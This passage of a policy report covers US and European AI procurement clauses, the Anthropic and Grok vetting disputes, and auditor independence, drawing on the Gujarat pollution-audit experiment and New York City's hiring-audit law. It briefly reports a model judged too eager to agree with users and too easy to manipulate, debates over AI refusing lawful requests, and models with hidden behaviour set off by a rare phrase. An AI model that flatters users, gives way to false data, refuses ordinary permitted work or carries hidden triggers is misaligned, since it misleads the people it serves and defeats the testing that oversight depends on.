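| Incident reporting | To CISA and the agency within 72 hours, with daily updates | Unchanged | Notice to the agency within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause |
| If the system fails | Suspension until fixed; supplier may owe removal costs | Costs capped by the contracting officer; notice and a chance to fix before termination | Suspension at any time; costs capped at 25% of the order |

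The right to test is the most useful part for an agency. It covers the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so the welfare agency, if it were federal, could put its 500 questions to the contractor's finished chatbot without showing them to the supplier first. All three versions give the government this right, but none requires an agency to use it.

Another provision would help the agency find the cause of a wrong answer. The March draft required the system to summarise its intermediate steps and link to the material it had used. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, reports that the final clause still covers retrieval sources, but only those the system records. If the housing chatbot's log shows it used last year's leaflet, the agency knows to call the contractor rather than the model's developer. According to the clause, a summary of the system's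 steps is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

#### When the model changes

The clause also covers models that change after testing. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old for 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. A caseworker who needs five minutes to check each answer can check 500 in about 42 hours, so even 15 days is long enough for an agency that has its questions ready.

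The contractor can promise less when another company controls the model. According to Zava, it must then pass on the developer's notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Anthropic, for example, gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its models on 30 November 2026. OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation tools on the same day, so a buyer who relied on them could have lost its means of testing when it needed to compare two models.

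If a change makes the system noticeably less truthful, more biased or less safe, the contractor must report it within seven days of identifying it. Claimants may have been getting worse answers for some time before the contractor identifies the change. A chatbot with a million conversations a year would have about 19,000 more during the seven days.

#### What counts as an incident

The 72-hour rule in the first two drafts used the definition of an incident from federal information security law, so wrong advice did not count as an incident, as with CISA's reporting form. The March draft required a separate channel for the government to raise "operational concerns" with the supplier, but claimants had no access to it.

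The final version of the US General Services Administration's AI contract clause requires a contractor to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The contractor therefore has to recognise its own breach. It shows compliance through its agreements with subcontractors, their signed statements and records of how it vetted them. An agency that wants better evidence has to run its own tests.

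#### What the suppliers objected to

Suppliers complained most about being held responsible for companies they don't control. The March draft made the contractor responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI. *FINAL Comments on Terms for AI* (2026), from the trade association Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, warned that excessive demands could drive companies out of the government market. The coalition's response to the June draft, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), argued that most contractors only integrate or use models, so they can't guarantee that a model is neutral, stop its developer's staff from reading content, or make the developer reveal intermediate steps.

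That objection is fair for facts only the developer knows, such as how it trained the model, but weaker for the finished product, which the contractor can test as easily as anyone. The association also wanted contractors freed from liability whenever a developer refused to cooperate, which would have left an agency that has a contract only with the integrator with nobody to hold responsible. GSA compromised by keeping the main contractor responsible for complying with the clause but requiring it only to make "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors.

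The June draft would have passed duties down to developers who publish models for anyone to download. The Professional Services Council, which represents contractors, called these duties unworkable, though it had welcomed some of GSA's other changes (PSC, 2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) points out that an AI provider may not know it is supporting a federal contract. The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this over the summer, while Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

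The suppliers' objections also reduced what they have to pay. If an agency ends a $2 million order because the supplier broke the rules, and removing the system costs $800,000, the cap limits the supplier's share to $500,000 and the agency pays the other $300,000.

#### What civil-liberties groups objected to

Civil-liberties groups were more worried about the government misusing its power over the models. Under the March draft, a system "must not refuse" a request because of the supplier's own policies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told MeriTalk that this would make AI less safe, since a system would have to answer regardless of the risks. The government has a legitimate complaint about excessive refusals, since a fraud investigator, for example, may need to ask how people forge tenancy agreements. But GSA could have asked for exceptions for particular jobs instead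 of banning a whole class of refusals. It dropped the rule in June.

The neutrality rules lasted longer. The March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas". The June draft removed the example but made the duty stricter, according to Pullin and colleagues, because suppliers would have had to "ensure" compliance rather than make commercial efforts to comply. The final version calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and for the model to acknowledge uncertainty.

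*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collected reactions to the result. Anex-Ries called it a significant improvement but thought officials could still use the wording to put political pressure on a supplier. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but objected to a nearby phrase that lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". She didn't know what that term meant. With secret benchmarks and an undefined term, a supplier would find it hard to contest a bad result.

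The clause applies only to language models, so it wouldn't cover the welfare agency's fraud model or a facial recognition app. Agencies can also buy outside GSA's contracts. The Defense Department often uses "other transaction agreements", which are largely exempt from federal purchasing regulations. GAO has found that these agreements carry a risk of less accountability and transparency. In July 2025 the department awarded four leading AI companies such agreements, worth up to $200 million each. Two of the four, Anthropic and xAI, were soon at the centre of disputes over how the government chooses its suppliers.

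### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude models had already passed several of the vetting steps. Agencies could get them through a GSA deal, and the Defense Department used them on classified networks. Anthropic and the department disagreed over the terms of use. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to exclude some uses even if they were legal, according to Hayes, Shirley and Timm of the law firm Burr & Forman. The company named two such uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

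The department argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. Anthropic argued that AI could make mass surveillance possible in ways lawmakers had not foreseen, and that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and allowed six months for the phase-out. The department relied on two laws that let the government exclude suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or subvert. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use, which it said included limits similar to Anthropic's. If so, Anthropic and the government may have disagreed less about the limits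 than about who would interpret and enforce them.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment, and she issued a preliminary injunction in late March. GSA put Anthropic back on its civilian purchasing schedules on 3 April, according to the contractors' blog Capture Corner. The appeals court in Washington, which was hearing the challenge under the second law, refused in April to suspend the Defense Department's label while it considered the case. These preliminary rulings don't settle whether the government acted legally. Relations had improved by 29 September, when Anthropic signed the White House's safety accord, but the accord doesn't show that the military had resumed buying.

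Test results did not decide the matter. Neither side based its public case on a failed evaluation, even though one of Anthropic's claims was testable. The department could have measured, or had an independent body with security clearance measure, how often Claude misidentifies targets in simulated operations, and published at least a summary. A six-month phase-out also fits poorly with the idea that the software was urgently dangerous, although replacing it on classified networks would take time whatever the reason.

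The dispute could have changed the rules for civilian contracts too. GSA's March draft, published a week after the president's order, would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". Combined with the draft's ban on refusals, the licence would have resembled the Defense Department's position. GSA had dropped both provisions by June.

### How Grok was admitted

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler on the social network X. The company apologised and blamed a change to the software around the model. Less than a week later, it announced its agreement with the Defense Department. In September GSA made Grok available to every federal agency for 42 cents each under an 18-month deal.

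Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked OMB to keep Grok out of government, arguing that it failed the administration's own standards of truthfulness and neutrality. Their request was a reasonable test of the "unbiased AI" order, since the Grok posts they cited were public and few people would call them neutral. But they relied on a handful of notorious answers, and xAI had since changed the system, so only new tests could have established how the version on offer behaved.

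According to press reports in February 2026, staff at the US General Services Administration (GSA) had evaluated Grok 4 and concluded a month earlier that it did not meet their safety expectations for general federal use. They reportedly found the model too eager to agree with users and too easy to manipulate with false or biased data. Those faults would matter in a benefits chatbot. GSA has not published the assessment, so outsiders can't judge the method or check whether other companies' models did much better.

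Despite the reported findings, the Defense Department agreed in the same month to use Grok on classified systems, and xAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" condition that Anthropic had refused. The department may have run secret tests of its own, and a fault that rules out a public chatbot might be tolerable in a tool for trained analysts. Putting a product on a purchasing list also doesn't commit any agency to using it for a particular job. But on the public evidence, the government admitted xAI and excluded Anthropic based on whether they accepted its terms, even though xAI had a poor test result and Anthropic had no reported test failure.

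### Chinese models

The US government has mostly judged Chinese models by where they come from. NASA and the Navy barred staff from using DeepSeek in January 2025, eight months before CAISI published its tests of the company's models. M-25-22 tells agencies to prefer American AI. GSA's March draft prohibited foreign AI altogether, including components. The June draft asked contractors only to "maximize" their use of American models.

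Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies worried about losing open-source AI. The final clause relaxes the rules on foreign control for "fully open" models, whose makers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. According to Will, the exception doesn't cover models released with only their weights. Chinese developers usually publish the weights of models such as GLM-5.2 without the full training data, so the exception probably won't help them.

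A rule based on origin has some advantages over testing. If a model runs on servers in China, the authorities there may be able to demand the data, however well the model scores, though this doesn't apply when a contractor downloads the weights and runs them in the United States. Testers also can't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour triggered by a rare phrase, but that is true of any model whose training outsiders can't inspect, including the American ones that agencies buy. CAISI's results don't support treating all Chinese models alike, since some of the ones it tested were easier to hijack than others.

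### Europe's model clauses

Public buyers in the European Union can use model contract clauses developed from terms Amsterdam wrote in 2018. The latest edition, from March 2025, has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. Under the full version, the supplier must manage risks, keep logs, hand over technical documentation and cooperate with an audit by the public body or by an auditor acting for it.

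An outside auditor can go further than the automated benchmarks in GSA's clause by also reading the documentation and examining how the supplier works. The European clauses also cover more kinds of AI. A city could use them to buy a model for detecting benefit fraud, and require error rates for different groups of claimants. But they are voluntary, whereas contracting officers at GSA must include its clause. A small town may also struggle to get a large software company to accept the European clauses.

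The clauses have become more useful because the EU postponed its AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. A city that buys a fraud model before then can still get documentation and a right to audit by requiring both in the contract.

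## How auditors are vetted and paid

Companies usually hire the outside auditors who examine them. The supplier of the housing chatbot can choose and pay its auditor, then hire a different one next year if the report is harsh. An auditor who wants to keep the work therefore has a reason to be lenient, and a reputation for leniency may even attract clients. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from inspections of polluting factories in India.

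### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and required degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated. But factories chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements and made up the figures.

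Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 factories. They randomly placed about half of the factories under a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
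3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of them, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones under both systems.

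| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the small particles in boiler smoke. The colleges found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories where the central fund paid them, so the improvement didn't depend on more honest firms joining the scheme.

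About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for some of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When a reading was over ten times the limit, more than 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power, compared with less than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

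The four changes were introduced together, so Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised that part. They tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that, over a longer period, the colleges might start colluding with the auditors.

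The experiment moved auditors from about a 2 to about a 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence. Auditors under the old system already had degrees and certificates and had to follow a rotation rule, so vetting had not been enough to make them honest.

### What an AI auditor could re-measure

The colleges could check the auditors because everyone measured the same pollutants at the same outlet by the same method. Some properties of AI systems can be checked in nearly the same way. For example, a second laboratory can run the same photographs through facial recognition software at the same threshold and should get almost the same rate of false matches.

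The housing chatbot is harder to check, but part of its audit would still work this way. Suppose the chatbot answers 450 of the caseworkers' 500 questions correctly, or 90%, which is below CDDO's default pass mark of 92%. A lenient auditor marks 20 of the wrong answers as right and reports 94%. A second examiner who re-marks 100 of the saved answers, chosen at random, has only about a 1% chance of drawing none of those 20. She works from the log, so any updates the developer has since made to the model don't affect her check.

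Re-marking would not catch an auditor who had chosen easy questions. The examiner would have to ask new ones, and the two scores could then differ by chance even if the audit was honest. A chatbot whose true accuracy is 94% would score 90% or less on 100 new questions about 8% of the time. Its score could also change if the model had been changed since the audit, so the contractor would have to keep the audited version available.

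Regulators could also look at where the results cluster, which was the researchers' simplest method. If dozens of chatbots scored 93% against a pass mark of 92%, regulators should check whether the tests were scored correctly.

Many of an auditor's conclusions cannot be checked by measuring again. For example, two honest auditors can disagree about whether an agency has enough caseworkers to take over difficult chats. A bonus for matching a second auditor's conclusion would encourage auditors to guess what the other will say. Assigning auditors randomly and paying them centrally could still help, because this removes the reason to please the client and does not require a correct figure to check the audit against.

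Gujarat's regulator also punished bad results. OMB's memorandum sets no fines, so more honest audits of US agencies might change little unless someone acted on the findings. Duflo and colleagues note that where auditors need a long time to learn a client's affairs, assignments may have to last longer than a year. That probably applies to AI, since an auditor may need weeks to get access to a supplier's system and understand it.

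### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 created the first compulsory market for AI auditors by requiring employers to get a yearly bias audit of some hiring software. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did with their pollution auditors.

The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women on to the next stage, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum. Impact ratios also don't show whether the software picked the people who could do the job.

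The city's rules let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Auditors can also leave out some past data if they disclose the omission. Two auditors who both follow the rules could therefore report different ratios for the same tool.

#### Few published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023 and searched for audits from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old, so the results may differ elsewhere or today.

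The title refers to the fact that outsiders can't tell why an audit is missing. The employer may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool doesn't count. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers can use the same tool and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city to comply, so the law had some effect that wouldn't show up in a count of audits.

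The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, whereas auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. This makes financial sense for the employer, because fines are at most $547,500 a year and a discrimination case that used the published ratios as evidence could cost far more. Employers hiding bad results could therefore explain why so few appear, even if every auditor is honest.

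Employers also left out a fifth of the ratios, because the city lets them omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups. The exemption makes statistical sense because ratios based on a handful of people are unreliable, but the city could have asked employers to combine several years of data.

#### The comptroller's check on the city

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit, published in December 2025, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

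The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints, so the state auditors tested the city's helpline by calling with made-up ones. Three quarters of their calls never reached the department. The operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The small number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

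The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned whether the companies' auditors were independent. Their review was like the colleges' repeat measurements in Gujarat, except that it checked the regulator. The violations are only potential because some depend on how one reads the law. But the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so the state auditors' review was probably more careful.

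The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed a lack of resources for its reliance on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to check that employers renew their audits each year and to ask for demonstrations of the software. But it would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a way to find violations without them, or fully investigate the 17 cases. Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement, which would benefit their firm because it sells audits under the law.

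#### Since the audit

Samuel Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive and sophisticated enforcement from the department in general, and mentions increased funding and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that at a city council hearing in October, Levine represented an administration that says it will emphasise enforcing existing laws. More staff could fix the misdirected complaints, but employers would still decide whether the law applies.

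The New York City Council is also considering new AI laws. Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, denied wanting to stifle innovation. One bill, Introduction 2602, would require a third party to validate AI systems before anyone could market, sell or deploy them. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the bill doesn't distinguish properly between levels of risk, and that several of the council's proposals would make companies meet standards that don't exist yet.

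Audits need agreed standards, as Local Law 144 showed when New York City required audits without settling what auditors should measure. One proposal for high-risk systems is to require risk assessment and documentation instead of mandatory approval, but a company could complete its documentation without anyone outside checking it.

### Designs for vetting auditors

Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that a testing or auditing body is competent and independent. For AI, the main international standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. It sets requirements for firms that certify other organisations' AI management systems, including rules on impartiality and on what their auditors need to know. A national accreditation body checks the certifying firm, which checks the supplier against a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

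The supplier still chooses and pays the certifying firm, as cloud companies do with FedRAMP's assessors. The certificate covers how the supplier manages AI, such as whether it has assigned responsibilities and assessed risks, so the housing chatbot's contractor could earn one even while the chatbot was quoting last year's savings limit.

The UK government chose to begin with individual auditors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, sets out plans for a code of ethics and a list of skills as the basis for a profession whose members might later be certified. The government considered accrediting firms but thought it too early because there are few settled standards to accredit them against. That is sensible, though a code of ethics does little to limit the client's power to hire a different auditor.

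Brundage and colleagues propose a system for the companies that develop the most advanced models, with private auditors under public oversight. They define four levels of assurance:

- The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all such companies.
- The second gives auditors more non-public information and makes them less dependent on the company's own statements. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
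- The third and fourth are not feasible yet. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

The levels would help buyers tell an audit based on interviews from one based on tests, which is hard to do at present. To protect auditors' independence, the proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw a firm's accreditation.

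The model for that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, but those companies still hire and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Brundage and colleagues say that other ways of paying auditors need urgent study, but the rest of their plan does not depend on finding one. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from the plan.

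The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the design closest to Gujarat's, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers then couldn't choose a lenient auditor or punish a strict one. But paying the fees would be voluntary, and the developers with the most to hide would have the least reason to join. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory and factories risked closure if they failed to submit one, about three in ten submitted nothing in a typical year.

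| Design | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new system | Chance | Central fund | Colleges that repeat 20% of measurements |
| Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer | The city, mostly after complaints |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The audited organisation | The audited organisation | An accreditation body |
| UK roadmap | The client | The client | Possibly a professional body, later |
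| Brundage and colleagues | The developer, with limits on shopping around | The developer, unless a better method emerges | A non-profit body under government oversight |
| Federation of American Scientists | The clearinghouse | Pooled industry fees | The clearinghouse, which accredits auditors |

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two leading developers have let outside evaluators work inside the company in return for some control over what the evaluators publish. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with four organisations. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for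 delays.

In November METR published its first results, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, a criticism that an evaluator without inside access could hardly have made. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. They can at least see that evidence is missing, while New York's job seekers can't tell whether an employer has withheld an audit.

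These arrangements are voluntary and concern the developers' own risks. A welfare agency would learn little from them about its chatbot.

### Cost, expertise, capture and false reassurance

Better audits cost more. Gujarat's central fund paid nearly twice the old price, and the colleges' visits cost extra. For AI, the checks can be cheap if the auditor keeps good records. Re-marking 100 of the housing chatbot's answers, at five minutes each, takes a caseworker a little over eight hours. Finding out whether the fraud model missed anyone costs much more. The cost is a reason to limit compulsory outside audits to systems that can seriously harm people, as the US Chamber of Commerce wants, but it is a poor reason to let those systems' suppliers pick their own auditors.

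A shortage of auditors would be harder to solve with money. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the experiment's first year, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it had room for. If only three firms can examine a certain kind of AI, assigning one at random gives little protection, especially if two of them already advise the supplier. Strict accreditation would shrink the pool further. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms with different skills work together. An agency can also divide the work, with specialists attacking the chatbot while experienced benefits staff judge its answers. Steady, well-paid work may increase the number of auditors, but Brundage and colleagues warn against letting quality fall as the number grows.

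The accreditor can also become too close to the industry or to politicians. The clearinghouse proposal carries both risks, because its money would come from developers who can leave, and the Federation of American Scientists itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. Agencies could address the first risk by buying only from suppliers that take part, much as Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. An outside body can address the second by checking the accreditor's work. New York's comptroller did this without needing the city's permission to publish, although the city could still decline to investigate the comptroller's findings.

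Finally, an audit can do harm by making people trust a bad system. Gujarat's regulator received reports in which nearly every factory met the particulate limit, and learned to ignore them. A welfare agency that buys an "audited" chatbot may be less sceptical, and may cancel its own tests to save money. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when they change, for example when the developer replaces the model. This would help only if buyers read the conditions. For the housing chatbot, it would be safer for the agency to keep running its 500 questions whatever certificate the contractor holds.
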